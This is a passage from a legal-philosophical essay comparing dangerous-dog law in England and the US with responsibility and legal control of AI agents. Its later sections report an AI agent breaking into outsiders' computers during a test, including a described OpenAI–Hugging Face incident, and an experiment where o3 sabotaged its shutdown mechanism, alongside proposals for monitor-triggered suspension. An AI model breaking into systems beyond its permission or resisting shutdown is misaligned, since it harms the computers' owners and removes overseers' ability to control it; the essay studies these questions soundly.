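American common law differs from English law on horses like the Henleys'. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, the keeper of a wild animal is liable without fault, much as under the English Act. The owner of a domestic animal is liable without fault if he knows, or has reason to know, that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its kind. Bolting in terror is normal for a horse, so Mirvahedy would probably have lost under this rule unless he could prove negligence. For dogs,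 many states go further and make owners liable even for a first bite.

### Licences, muzzles and destruction orders

A licence can prevent an injury, rather than compensate the victim afterwards as damages do. Under the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976, a private keeper in Britain needs a council licence for an animal such as a lion or a cobra. The council checks that the keeper is suitable and will have insurance, and that the animal's accommodation is secure. Dog owners need no such licence. Britain abolished its ordinary dog licence in 1987, and the RSPCA, an animal welfare charity, wants it back, according to Fagg, Bish and Rinne in *'Our son's jaw was left in pieces after dog attack'*.

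Courts can order an owner to keep a dangerous dog under proper control. They can require a muzzle or a lead, keep the dog out of certain places, or have a male neutered if this would make him less dangerous. Section 3 of the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 also makes it a crime to let any dog be dangerously out of control, even at home. The Animal Sentience Committee (2025), which advises the government on animal welfare, explains that reasonable fear of an injury is enough, even if the dog bites nobody. If the dog kills someone, its owner can go to prison for up to 14 years.

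A court that convicts an owner because his dog injured someone must also order the dog's destruction unless it is satisfied that the dog would not endanger the public, according to the Sentencing Council's *Destruction and contingent destruction order*. As in the Parole Board's test for IPP prisoners, doubt about the danger counts against release. The original 1991 Act was harsher. According to *The Dangerous Dogs Act* (2023), courts had to order a dog's death after a single injury, even if the real cause was the owner's poor control. Parliament removed that requirement in 1997.

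A court can now make a contingent destruction order, which spares the dog as long as its owner keeps it under proper control. VHS Fletchers' *Dangerous dog prosecutions* quotes guidance that a court should not order destruction if conditions such as a muzzle would remove the danger. The court must consider the dog's history of aggression and the owner's history of controlling it, so two equally aggressive dogs can be treated differently if one has a more careful owner. The *Dangerous Dogs (Amendment) Act 1997* also gave magistrates the power to order a dog's destruction when nobody is prosecuted, for example because the owner cannot be found.

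### Banning dogs by type

Section 1 of the *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* applies to dogs based on how they look, regardless of what they have done. It originally named the pit bull terrier and the Japanese tosa, and it lets ministers add other types that they think were bred for fighting. The list now has five types. A "type" is broader than a breed, because a crossbred dog counts if it has enough of the type's physical features. If the prosecution alleges that a dog belongs to a banned type, the owner has to show that it does not.

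Ministers added the XL Bully, a large and muscular dog, to the list of banned dogs after a series of fatal attacks. The BBC's *What is the XL bully ban and how dangerous are the dogs?* sets out the rules for England and Wales. Since 31 December 2023, nobody may breed, sell, give away or abandon an XL Bully. Since 1 February 2024, nobody may own one without a certificate of exemption. Owners had to apply before that date, pay £92.40 and have the dog microchipped and neutered. They must keep it securely at home, and on a lead and muzzled in public. PDSA's *Banned dog breeds* (2026) adds that owners have not needed liability insurance since 1 July 2026, but from 1 November they may not leave a young child alone with the dog.

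| What officials counted | Number of dogs |
|---|---|
| XL Bullies, by the government's first estimate | about 10,000 |
| XL Bullies that owners registered | over 57,000 |
| Living XL Bullies with certificates, January 2026 | 55,837 |
| XL Bullies that owners had put down for compensation | 406 |
| Suspected banned dogs of all types that police seized, February to September 2024 | 4,586 |
| Dogs that police destroyed in the same months | 848 |

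The registration and compensation totals come from Defra's *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report on XL Bullies* (2026), the January figure from Defra's *Request for information* (2026), and the police figures from the BBC. The figures show that the "ban" has mostly meant lifelong restrictions, since the great majority of registered dogs are still alive.

Seizures clearly rose a great deal, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The BBC compares the 4,586 dogs with 283 in the whole of 2023. However, the BBC's *100 dogs a month destroyed since XL bully ban* gives the same 283 for only 19 police forces, which seized 1,991 dogs in the first eight months of 2024. At least one of these comparisons probably uses the wrong baseline.

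Expert assessors also told the BBC that as many as a third of the registered dogs may not be XL Bullies. Cautious owners had good reason to register a borderline dog, because keeping it unregistered could lead to prosecution. In February 2026 they still had no way to withdraw a certificate, so a harmless dog that is not an XL Bully might have to wear a muzzle for life.

### Attacks since the XL Bully rules

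Fagg and colleagues report that 42 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales recorded 30,276 cases of an out-of-control dog injuring a person or guide dog in 2023, 31,276 in 2024 and 32,746 in 2025. The number rose by 21 per cent in 2023, about 3 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025.

Mark Hobrough, the police chiefs' lead on dangerous dogs, claimed that the ban had "driven down the number of dog attacks", according to Police Professional's *More than 4,500 XL Bully dogs seized by police since ban*. Attacks have kept rising since 2023, though more slowly, so he could be right only if they would have risen faster without the ban. The slower growth would also fit another explanation: many of the dogs bought during the pandemic lockdowns, when training was hard to find, had already grown up by then.

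Official figures do not record the type of dog, so they cannot separate the two explanations. They would be a weak test of the ban in any case. Suppose, using invented rates, that one XL Bully in 1,000 and one other dog in 10,000 seriously injures someone each year. With 57,000 XL Bullies in a population of about 11 million dogs, XL Bullies would injure 57 people a year and other dogs about 1,100. Even if the ban prevented every XL Bully attack, the total would fall by only 5 per cent, and a small increase in attacks by other dogs could hide the change. The ban would also restrict 999 XL Bullies that injured no one that year for each one that did.

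Deaths are more relevant because the government justified the ban by XL Bullies' disproportionate share of them, but they are too few to show a trend. A witness told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that deaths had been steady at about three a year and then rose to ten. Vet Times' *XL bully ban repeats past failures says leading vet* reports 15 in 2023 and eight by mid-November 2024, but delays in registering deaths make the figures hard to compare. The number would probably have fallen somewhat even without the ban, because 2023 was unusually bad. The muzzle rule does not apply at home, where several of the victims died.

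Buyers can get round a ban by choosing a similar dog. A male dog counts as an XL Bully only if it is at least 20 inches tall at the shoulder. Vet Times' *Rise in pocket bully dogs 'inevitable', experts warn* (2026) describes breeders who reportedly promote shorter dogs, known as pocket bullies, that are just as powerful. A pocket bully shattered a small boy's jaw while his family was trick-or-treating in Sussex in October 2024.

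Critics of the ban would rather focus on owners. In *Targeting XL Bully won't solve dog aggression, new study warns*, Mansfield (2026) reports that the criminologist Lisa Sparkes argues for laws about irresponsible ownership, training and socialisation. *The Use of Structured Professional Judgement* proposes assessing each dog's bite risk with the kind of method psychiatrists use for people. But an assessor usually sees a dog only after someone has reported trouble, and a very powerful dog can kill in its first attack. This is the best argument for restricting a type in advance, but it requires evidence that the type is unusually dangerous, and the Animal Sentience Committee found an "evidence void" on that question. A backbench bill, UK Parliament's *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 (Amendment) Bill* (2026), would make ministers publish comparative data on deaths before banning another type.

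On present evidence, the muzzle rule is easier to defend than the rest of the ban. Wearing a muzzle on walks is a fairly small burden for a dog and could prevent a terrible injury. Keeping a dog in a police kennel for months while experts measure it is much harder on the animal, and the police were expected to spend £25 million on kennels and vets in a year, up from £4 million.

### The owner's right to a hearing in American law

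American constitutional law protects an owner's interest in his dog, but for a long time it did so only weakly. George Sentell sued a New Orleans railway company for killing his valuable Newfoundland. Louisiana law allowed him to claim damages only if he had listed the dog for tax, and only up to the value he had declared. In *Sentell v. New Orleans & Carrollton Railroad* (1897), the US Supreme Court upheld the law. The Court regarded dogs as an imperfect kind of property, and said a state could have them destroyed to protect the public even if they were property in the fullest sense.

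Modern courts usually expect officials to give an owner notice and a hearing before they kill his dog, except in an emergency. In *Mansour v. King County* (2006), a county in Washington State had ordered a man to remove his dog from the county. An appeals court ruled that the county had to tell him which rule he had allegedly broken, prove its case on the balance of probabilities, and let him call for witnesses and records. These protections help a dog whose owner wants to keep it, but not a stray, which has no owner to claim them.

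### Differences from committing a person

| | Committing a dangerous person | Controlling a dangerous dog in England |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is heard?** | The person confined, usually with a lawyer | The owner |
| **Is membership of a group enough?** | No, the court needs evidence about him | Yes, for restrictions on the five banned types |
| **Is killing an ordinary measure?** | No, the state may only confine and treat him | Yes, if the court is not satisfied that the dog is safe |

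A delirious patient cannot instruct a lawyer or dispute a witness's account, so the law finds someone to speak for him. A dog can't do these things either, and hearing only its owner may not be enough. An owner who loves his dog can represent it well, but one who is tired of it or can't afford an expert may not, even though its life may depend on the case.

Quarantine can also cover a whole group, but it is brief, whereas a registered XL Bully is restricted for life. Restricting a dog because of its type is less serious than doing the same to a person, because a dog cannot understand a muzzle as an insult. That excuses muzzling a dog because of its type but not killing it, since death harms the dog whether or not it understands why.

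### The animal-ethics objection

The philosopher Tom Regan argued that many animals have lives that matter to them, and that people must not treat them merely as resources. On this view, a dog that bites is an innocent threat, much like the man in case A. Its owner may have chained it up, failed to train it or bought it from a breeder who bred for aggression. The state then kills the dog for a danger that people created, and the owner can often buy another.

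One reply, which many philosophers accept, is that a dog loses less by dying than a person does because it has no plans for later life. This shows that a dog's life may count for less, but not that killing a dog is acceptable when a locked gate would be enough.

A better reply is that the alternatives to killing may be cruel. The man in case A can recover, understand why he is in hospital and look forward to leaving. A dog that attacks everyone who comes near it might spend ten years alone in a kennel, and the Animal Sentience Committee lists prolonged kennelling among the main harms of the present law. A painless death may be kinder for such a dog, but this reply applies to very few dogs, and only if somebody has looked seriously for a better home.

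The third common reply, that owners already protect their animals' interests, fails when the owner is the problem. A court could appoint an advocate for the dog, as Connecticut has allowed in cruelty cases since 2016. The animal has more at stake in a destruction hearing than in most cruelty cases. The objection supports making the state prove that no milder measure would work, though it does not show that courts should never have a dog killed.

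### Case D

Suppose the dog in case D is not a banned type, that it bit both victims as they came through the front gate, and that each needed a few stitches.

If a dog has bitten more than one person, its owner should compensate the last person it bit. Dogs normally bite visitors only in particular circumstances, such as when they are defending their territory, and after the first bite the owner knew that this dog would bite in those circumstances. Whether he must also compensate the first person depends on what he knew before that bite, or on whether he was careless.

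The owner may also be guilty of a crime under section 3. Not wanting the dog to bite is no defence, though it makes him less blameworthy than a man who trained his dog to attack. If he left the gate unlocked after the first bite, he deserves some punishment for that.

An expert should then assess the dog, what provoked it and how hard it bit. If the expert confirms that it bites only strangers at the gate, the court should make a contingent destruction order. The owner would have to lock the gate, shut the dog away when visitors come, and keep it muzzled and on a lead in public. If he can't be trusted to do this, the court should look for a more reliable keeper before it has the dog killed. Destruction would be justified if the dog had attacked without warning and caused severe injuries, and no keeper could control it safely.

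If the dog were an unregistered XL Bully, the owner would also be committing a crime just by having it. The court could still spare the dog if it was satisfied that the dog was safe, taking into account whether the owner was a fit person to keep it. Under the Sentencing Council's *Contingent Destruction Order*, the owner would then have two months to get a certificate of exemption.

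## Deciding whether an AI system is a responsible agent

Nobody seriously asks whether the dog in case D was to blame for biting two people, but it is harder to decide whether the AI agent in case E is responsible for what it did. During a test it entered outsiders' computer systems without anyone's permission, and it may have explained why in a log, in good English. If a man had done this, a court would presume he was responsible unless it was given a reason to doubt it. That presumption rests on long experience of ordinary adults. Nobody has comparable experience of AI agents, so the case for blaming one has to start from evidence about the system itself.

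### Acting, suffering harm and deserving blame

People often confuse three questions about an AI system, though the answers can differ: whether it can act towards goals, whether it can be harmed, and whether it can fairly be blamed.

| | Does it act towards goals? | Can we harm it? | Can we fairly blame it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newborn baby | Hardly | Yes | No |
| The dog in case D | Yes | Yes | No |
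| The robber in case B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company | Yes, through its staff | Only financially, since it feels nothing | Disputed |

Most Western legal systems already hold companies criminally responsible, as Simmler and Markwalder point out in *Guilty Robots?* (2018), so a defendant need not have feelings. But a company acts through employees who understand what they are doing, and there may be no such person behind a particular decision by an AI agent.

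Today's agents plainly act towards goals. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser and wrote working attacks on them, almost always without human guidance after the first instruction. No one knows whether such a system can be harmed. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) says that scientists have not generally agreed on signs of sentience, the capacity for feelings.

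Alexander and Simon also distinguish two meanings of "agency". In research on capabilities, a system has agency if it is intelligent, can affect its surroundings and has stable goals. Lawyers and philosophers usually require more, including a sense of right and wrong and the capacity to take responsibility. A system could skillfully break into a hundred computers and still have agency only in the capabilities sense.

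### Does it understand that the act is wrong?

Most current AI agents run on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Such a model will usually answer correctly when asked whether hacking is wrong. Researchers test how consistent its moral answers are by changing details of the question that shouldn't affect them.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) asked four models to decide who was at fault in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather in the story, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, which is about how often the same model gave a different verdict on an unaltered story. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent.

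The format of the question affected the models' verdicts most. The researchers tried three formats on a smaller sample, and a model gave the same verdict in all three only 35.7 per cent of the time. But in one format the model gave advice in its own words, which another model sorted into a verdict. When two people sorted a sample weighted towards unclear cases, they agreed on only 66 per cent, so some of the apparent changes may come from the sorting.

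In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant emotional pictures and stories to the moral cases they gave models. These could shift the models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even when the right answer was clear. Smells and background noise affect human moral judgements too, so unstable judgements don't by themselves prove that a model lacks understanding.

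*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) provides contrasting evidence. In its test, eight models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. Irrelevant changes often altered how many features a model listed, but the content stayed largely the same. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a model may notice a broken promise however someone tells the story, yet give it a different weight each time.

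Verdicts in the forum study changed most in ambiguous disputes. Breaking into a stranger's computer is not very ambiguous, so a current agent would probably call it wrong fairly consistently. But these experiments test judgements about stories, not whether an agent busy with a task would notice that it was doing something it would call wrong.

### Do moral reasons change what it does?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when the researchers told it to allow "the machine", rather than "yourself", to be shut down. They changed the wording of the order but not the moral reasons for obeying it, so the experiment did not test whether o3 responds to those reasons.

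Arbel and colleagues argue that competent AI agents will respond to legal penalties, refraining from a harmful act if the penalty would set back their goals more than the act would advance them. They may be right, but responding to penalties isn't the same as responding to moral reasons. A man who returns a wallet only because he is on camera is responding to the risk of being caught, not to the fact that the wallet belongs to someone else.

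Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, thinks language models do not act for reasons at all. A model turns an input into probabilities for possible outputs, and picking an output at random is not a choice. People give the model's words their meaning, and the model is not committed to those words as a speaker would be.

Keshet is right about random picking. But a description of the mechanism can't by itself settle whether an AI agent acts for reasons, because a complete description of a human brain's neurons wouldn't include reasons either. We credit people with acting for reasons partly because their conduct changes in the right way when the reasons change, and researchers could look for the same pattern in an AI agent.

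### Which thing would we blame?

A man has one body and, usually, one continuous memory, so once we know he did it, we know whom to blame. In case E, at least three things could count as the wrongdoer.

| Candidate | What it is | Difficulty with blaming it |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained weights, the numbers that largely determine how the system responds | Many other copies run on the same weights and broke into nothing |
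| The running instance | One copy working on one task, with its own instructions and record | It may last only minutes, and anyone with access can start another |
| The persona | The character the system displays, such as a patient assistant | Many instances can display it, and one instance can display several |

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, objects to punishing either the instance or the model. If a court punished the instance, the user could open a new chat and commit the same crime again. If it punished the model, the punishment would fall on "innocent" instances.

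The other instances aren't to blame for the break-in, even if the same weights would have led them to do the same in the same circumstances. Blaming them would be like blaming the robber in case B for his next robbery before he commits it. The shared tendency does make every copy dangerous, which is a reason to take precautions with all of them.

Alexander and Simon also reject the persona as a responsible agent. They accept that a persona can stay fairly consistent across instances, but deny that this makes it a lasting individual who can answer for past acts. If two actors play the same villain and one really stabs someone on stage, the other is not to blame.

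Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI system's act to a human, from "thick" identity, which divides AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. These units are hard to identify because copies of several companies' models may work on one task, and engineers may replace an agent's parts one by one until nothing of the original remains.

Identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrate thick identity. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if the twins want the same things and don't mind which of them succeeds, a court must punish both to deter either, and should treat them as a single agent.

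Grouping agents by shared goals is a sensible way to decide where penalties will work, but a poor way to decide who is guilty. If Betty commits a fraud that Anna knew nothing about, Anna isn't guilty just because she would have been pleased by it. Two AI instances with the same goal might therefore be treated as a single unit for deterrence, even though each one's blame has to be judged separately.

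Asking an AI system whether it was responsible won't settle the question. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trains models to identify as different things, including their weights, one instance or a whole family of models. If training can change what a model means by "I", its answer is poor evidence of who acted.

An AI system's behaviour gives only a hint of whether it is a responsible agent. In the Palisade experiments, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told in the prompt that this was their only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. But the models may have been continuing a familiar kind of story about a machine facing permanent shutdown.

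### Could punishment mean anything to it?

A robber sent to prison loses years of his life, and the court that convicts him tells him that he did wrong. People can stop an AI system and store its weights and state. Alexander and Simon point out that this has no close human parallel, because a prisoner lives through his detention. A system restarted after ten years might continue as though no time had passed.

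Krook calls AI agents psychopaths that only appear to feel guilt. He is more confident than the evidence allows, since nobody has a reliable way to find out what an AI system feels, if it feels anything. Courts judge a defendant's remorse partly by what the defendant says, so to judge an AI system's remorse in the same way, they would need to know how accurately it can report its own states.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed. In one experiment, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model used information the records did not contain. In another experiment, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

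Two further tests had discouraging results. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports that models were no more accurate about their own "temperature", a setting that controls how random their output is, than about another model's. In *Don't Ask* (2026), models rated their own internal states with a number. When researchers altered an emotion-like state inside a model, its rating changed as expected, but often followed a different state more closely than the one the model was asked to rate.

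So an agent's statement that it regrets the break-in, or that it feels nothing, is weak evidence of what it feels.

### Theories of AI guilt

Gabriel Hallevy, one of the writers Krook cites, holds that an AI system can be criminally liable if it meets the elements of a crime in functional terms. A court could then ask whether the agent had registered that it lacked permission and carried on anyway, which investigators could often check from its records. The court would not have to ask whether the agent felt anything. But the man in case A knew he was attacking someone and meant to, and he was not responsible. A functional theory would also need functional versions of the excuses, and those would bring back the question of moral reasons.

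Simmler and Markwalder think guilt depends on how people treat one another, not on free will, which nobody can prove even in humans. We learn not to trust a vending machine that keeps our money, but we insist that a thief should have obeyed the law, and punishing him maintains confidence in the rule. A robot could therefore be guilty once people treated it as they treat the thief. In 2018, they thought nobody would yet declare a robot guilty.

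The sow that a court hanged at Falaise is a problem for this theory. Simmler and Markwalder say that attributions of guilt are not arbitrary, because they must serve the purpose of criminal law. Hanging the sow may have served that purpose by restoring confidence in the law, but the sow was not to blame. The theory explains when courts are likely to blame AI systems better than it explains when they should.

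Alexander and Simon suggest six criteria for recognising an AI system as a person with rights: reasoning, autonomy, lasting identity, sentience or consciousness, a firm inclination to act morally, and the ability to make and keep promises. They judge that present language models fall short of these criteria. The list is better suited to deciding who has rights than who can be blamed, because the robber in case B is responsible although he has no firm inclination to act morally.

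Howells-Whitaker and Lazar follow the philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person needs a sense of justice and a conception of a good life. They argue that a system without feelings could have both, so they would not require sentience. They doubt that present agents have both capacities, or that future ones will unless developers deliberately build them in. Both capacities must also last, so an instance that runs for a few minutes is a poor candidate.

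*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that no hidden fact decides who is a person. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. Courts can seize a ship to pay for harm it caused, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, though neither law assumes that the ship or river is conscious. This approach is useful for deciding who pays or whom to sue. But a court that seizes a ship isn't blaming it, so the example doesn't show that blame becomes fair because a society finds it convenient.

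### What the evidence supports in case E

The agent in case E acted towards a goal, but present evidence doesn't show that it was responsible. It would probably have called the break-in wrong if asked, but nobody has shown that moral reasons could have stopped it or that punishment would mean anything to it. It therefore doesn't yet qualify for box 1 of Corrado's table, where the state may punish. A future system with a lasting identity and a proven response to moral reasons might qualify.

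Investigators should first find out whether the agent had any sign that the computers belonged to outsiders. If it treated them as part of the test, it made a mistake of fact that might excuse a person too.

If they saved the agent's state just before the break-in, they can also restart it from that moment 200 times, which no court can do with a human thief. In half the runs, a file shows that the break-in would cut off a patient's breathing machine, and in the other half that it would interrupt a music player. The instructions and the chance of detection stay the same. If the agent stops far more often when the patient is at risk, and still does so when the file avoids obvious words such as "hospital", that would be real evidence that moral reasons affect its conduct. If it breaks in equally often in both cases, the case for blaming it is very weak, however well it discusses ethics in its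 log.

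## Choosing legal controls for a dangerous AI system

The company running the AI agent in case E has to decide at once whether to stop it, long before anyone can settle whether the agent was to blame for entering outsiders' computers. Later, a court may have to decide who pays for the damage. For both decisions, present law starts by treating the agent as somebody's property.

### Who answers for an AI system now

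*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) explains that an AI system in the United States is not a legal person with its own rights and duties. The law has not settled whether it is a product, a service or something else. Because the agent is not a legal person, the company can stop or delete it without a hearing, and the owners of the computers can sue only people and companies.

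Victims who sue over harm done by an AI agent might have trouble winning. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the person or company behind it exercises, so an operator could escape liability by failing to control its agent. A victim who alleges carelessness usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, but *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes AI systems as more autonomous and unpredictable than ever. Krook calls the result a "responsibility gap", the philosopher Andreas Matthias's term for harm that nobody answers for. The European Commission had proposed a directive on AI liability but announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

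Criminal law has a similar gap. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who had a crossbow and meant to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. Krook thinks a person who encouraged Chail this way would probably have been guilty of a crime. The law could not hold the chatbot responsible, and the judge did not focus on the company that provided it.

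Some American states have tried to rule out any other status for AI. Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander analysed this legislation in *Denying Personhood to AI* (2026). *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states since 2022, and four states have enacted them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The early bills were mainly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of rivers and other natural things. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) found that Washington, South Carolina and Missouri use a list of eleven excluded categories, including AI and weather, copied from Utah's law.

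These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognising an AI system as a person later. Some supporters reasonably fear that companies would otherwise blame their AI systems to avoid liability, but a ban on personhood doesn't help a victim whose claim fails because the company had too little control over the system. Newer bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin also declare that AI systems are not sentient. Unlike who may own property, that is a question of fact that a statute can't settle.

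Case E has a real counterpart. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI moved to contain the agents and later paused some of its training for two weeks. The inquiries concerned companies rather than agents. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI and other AI companies, though Axios reports that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

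### The agent as an owned animal

Krook proposes adapting the *Animals Act 1971*, the English law that makes some animal keepers strictly liable, meaning they must pay for harm even when they were careful. The agent would remain property, and its keeper would owe the same damages whether he had watched it closely or ignored it. Failing to control an agent would therefore no longer help him in court. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites David Vladeck's argument that, with advanced AI systems, strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate the losses.

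An adapted Act would have to define which AI systems count as a dangerous species. For an ordinary animal, the Act applies a test of what is normal for its kind, and people have kept dogs long enough to know what is normal for them. Companies replace their models every few months, so a court could hardly decide what is normal for one. A test based on ability would work better. If an agent could break into computers unaided, its keeper would be liable even for its first break-in, and the company in case E would be liable however carefully it had isolated the test.

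The law would also have to identify the keeper, which is harder for an AI system than for a dog. One company may have trained the model, another may have deployed it, and a user may have given it the task. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Noam Kolt to divide liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and to pay for repairing it. If a user asks an agent to book a holiday and it steals the tickets, the developer should bear most of the cost, because it could have tested the model for this.

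Krook would go further and make users criminally liable without proof of fault for risks that are common knowledge. This is harder to defend than making a careful keeper pay compensation, because a conviction condemns someone who may have done nothing to deserve it. If the risk was common knowledge, prosecutors could often prove recklessness anyway. Krook's other proposal, an offence of knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards, avoids convicting blameless people because the offender has chosen to do wrong.

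Damages come too late for some harms, and no company could pay for a catastrophe, so the animal model would also need licences and compulsory insurance. The animal model also gives the agent itself no protection, since its owner could have it deleted as easily as a dog's owner can have a healthy dog put down.

### A commitment procedure for AI systems

Alexander and Simon set out a procedure for future AI systems that qualify as persons, which in their view present language models do not. They offer it as a fallback in case somebody builds such systems, not as a reason to build them. It works roughly like this:

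1. Each system chooses a representative in advance, who may be a human or another AI system. It also promises to report any dangerous goals it detects in itself.
2. A trusted monitoring AI, which is not a person, looks for signs of risk under published rules. If it finds them, it suspends the system.
3. The suspension preserves the system's weights and state, so that engineers can restart it.
4. The representative argues the system's case. If the system never chose one, the reviewers appoint one.
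5. A board of humans and AI persons decides whether to restart the system or keep it suspended, and the representative can appeal.
6. The government may have the system retrained, as a court may order treatment for a patient, but judges must examine this very closely.
7. Reviews follow at fixed intervals, and the government may have to justify each renewal.
8. If the system has already done serious harm, a criminal trial follows the suspension. The standard of proof is higher, because the punishment could be permanent alteration or deletion.

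The procedure depends on the difference between suspension and deletion. Alexander and Simon think an AI person would have a right to continue existing, much as humans have a right to life. Deletion would violate that right. Suspension would restrict only the system's liberty, and governments may restrict people's liberty if they follow a fair procedure. A suspended system feels nothing and doesn't age. Storage is practical too, since Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

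American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure a person is owed. They weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk, and what the government needs. Pausing the agent in case E for a day would harm it very little, while leaving it running might harm outsiders a great deal. The monitor could therefore pause it first, and the board could hear the case afterwards. Deletion should require a full hearing beforehand, because nobody could undo a mistaken deletion.

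The monitor's forecasts are the weakest part. Suppose one system in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 99 per cent of the dangerous systems and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Among 100,000 systems, it would suspend 99 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of its suspensions would be correct. Alexander and Simon accept that forecasting may be the most controversial part of their plan, but are encouraged by precedents such as no-fly lists and the American laws on sexually violent predators. But the fact that governments have confined or restricted people on the basis of forecasts doesn't show that they were right to do so. A better defence is that most of the 999 mistakes would be minor if the board restarted harmless systems within days.

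### When the system is responsible

Alexander and Simon model this procedure on civil commitment and quarantine, but their criteria for an AI person include the capacity to take responsibility for its actions. A system that met these criteria would probably belong in box 1 of Corrado's table, with the robber in case B. Under the punishment principle, the state would have to leave it running until it committed a crime, whatever the monitor had found. Quarantine is a poor precedent because a responsible system, unlike an infection, could decide not to do harm.

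The rule against confining responsible agents might give the most capable agents the strongest claim to freedom. An agent that ignored moral reasons would have no such claim, however well it could hack. But a system that could pass a serious test of responsibility would probably be very capable in other ways too. The rule is also most dangerous when a responsible agent can do terrible harm with little preparation, as a powerful AI system might.

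The makers of an AI system have duties that strangers lack, but these duties do not cancel the agent's own claim. A company that builds an agent capable of attacking hospitals certainly owes the hospitals protection. It must meet that duty mainly beforehand, by testing the agent, limiting what it can reach, or not building it. Similarly, a robber's parents may be partly to blame for how he turned out, but they still can't lock him up when he is thirty. Bradley and Saad (2025) add in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that a company can hardly plead self-defence for destroying a system that it created knowing the danger.

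The company may still refuse the agent passwords, money or internet access. Withholding access to other people's property doesn't detain the agent, just as a bank doesn't detain the robber in case B by locking its vault. Such limits become confinement only when they leave the agent able to do almost nothing.

Another reply uses Slobogin's argument that the state may detain people whom threats of punishment cannot influence. Such threats might not influence an agent if prison would take nothing from it and other copies could carry on its work. This would be a good reason to treat it differently from the robber, but the law might be able to make it deterrable. As AI Frontiers reports, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, so that the law can hold them to account. An agent with property would have something to lose,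 and a judge could also cut off its computing power. If these threats worked, the agent would no longer be undeterrable and would regain its claim to freedom.

Arbel, Salib, Goldstein and their colleagues propose that an AI agent act through a special kind of company, an "A-corp". The company's human owners would normally risk only the value of their stake, though they could have to pay more under existing doctrines. Alexander and Simon see no problem with stopping an AI system whose personhood is only corporate, because the state can dissolve any company it has created. But if an A-corp held $1,000 and its agent did $1 million of damage, the victims might recover very little unless the law required insurance.

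It is also uncertain whether threats would influence AI agents. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. AI Frontiers warns that a rogue agent could use property rights to gather wealth and power. Giving an agent property to deter it would therefore be risky until experiments showed that the threat of losing the property changed the agent's behavior.

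The best reply is that suspension does the system little harm, since it does not live through the time as a prisoner does. When it resumes, its projects may still have failed and the people it worked with may be gone. It would also have lost, for a time, its chance to decide against the crime. But Morse's objection to preventive detention is about lost liberty, and it has much less force against a week's suspension than against imprisonment. A brief suspension of even a responsible system can therefore be justified if the evidence is specific and the threatened harm is grave.

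Guaranteeing that a system will be restarted may also make people safer. Alexander and Simon argue that a capable system has less reason to resist being switched off if the law credibly guarantees that it will be preserved and its case reviewed.

### Confinement and retraining by default

The state normally leaves an adult free until it has a reason to confine him. AI developers instead build every system in a controlled environment and release it only when they are satisfied. If the systems can be harmed, this practice confines a whole population by default, without evidence that each member is dangerous. *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims, 2025) examines the conflict between protecting people and protecting AI systems.

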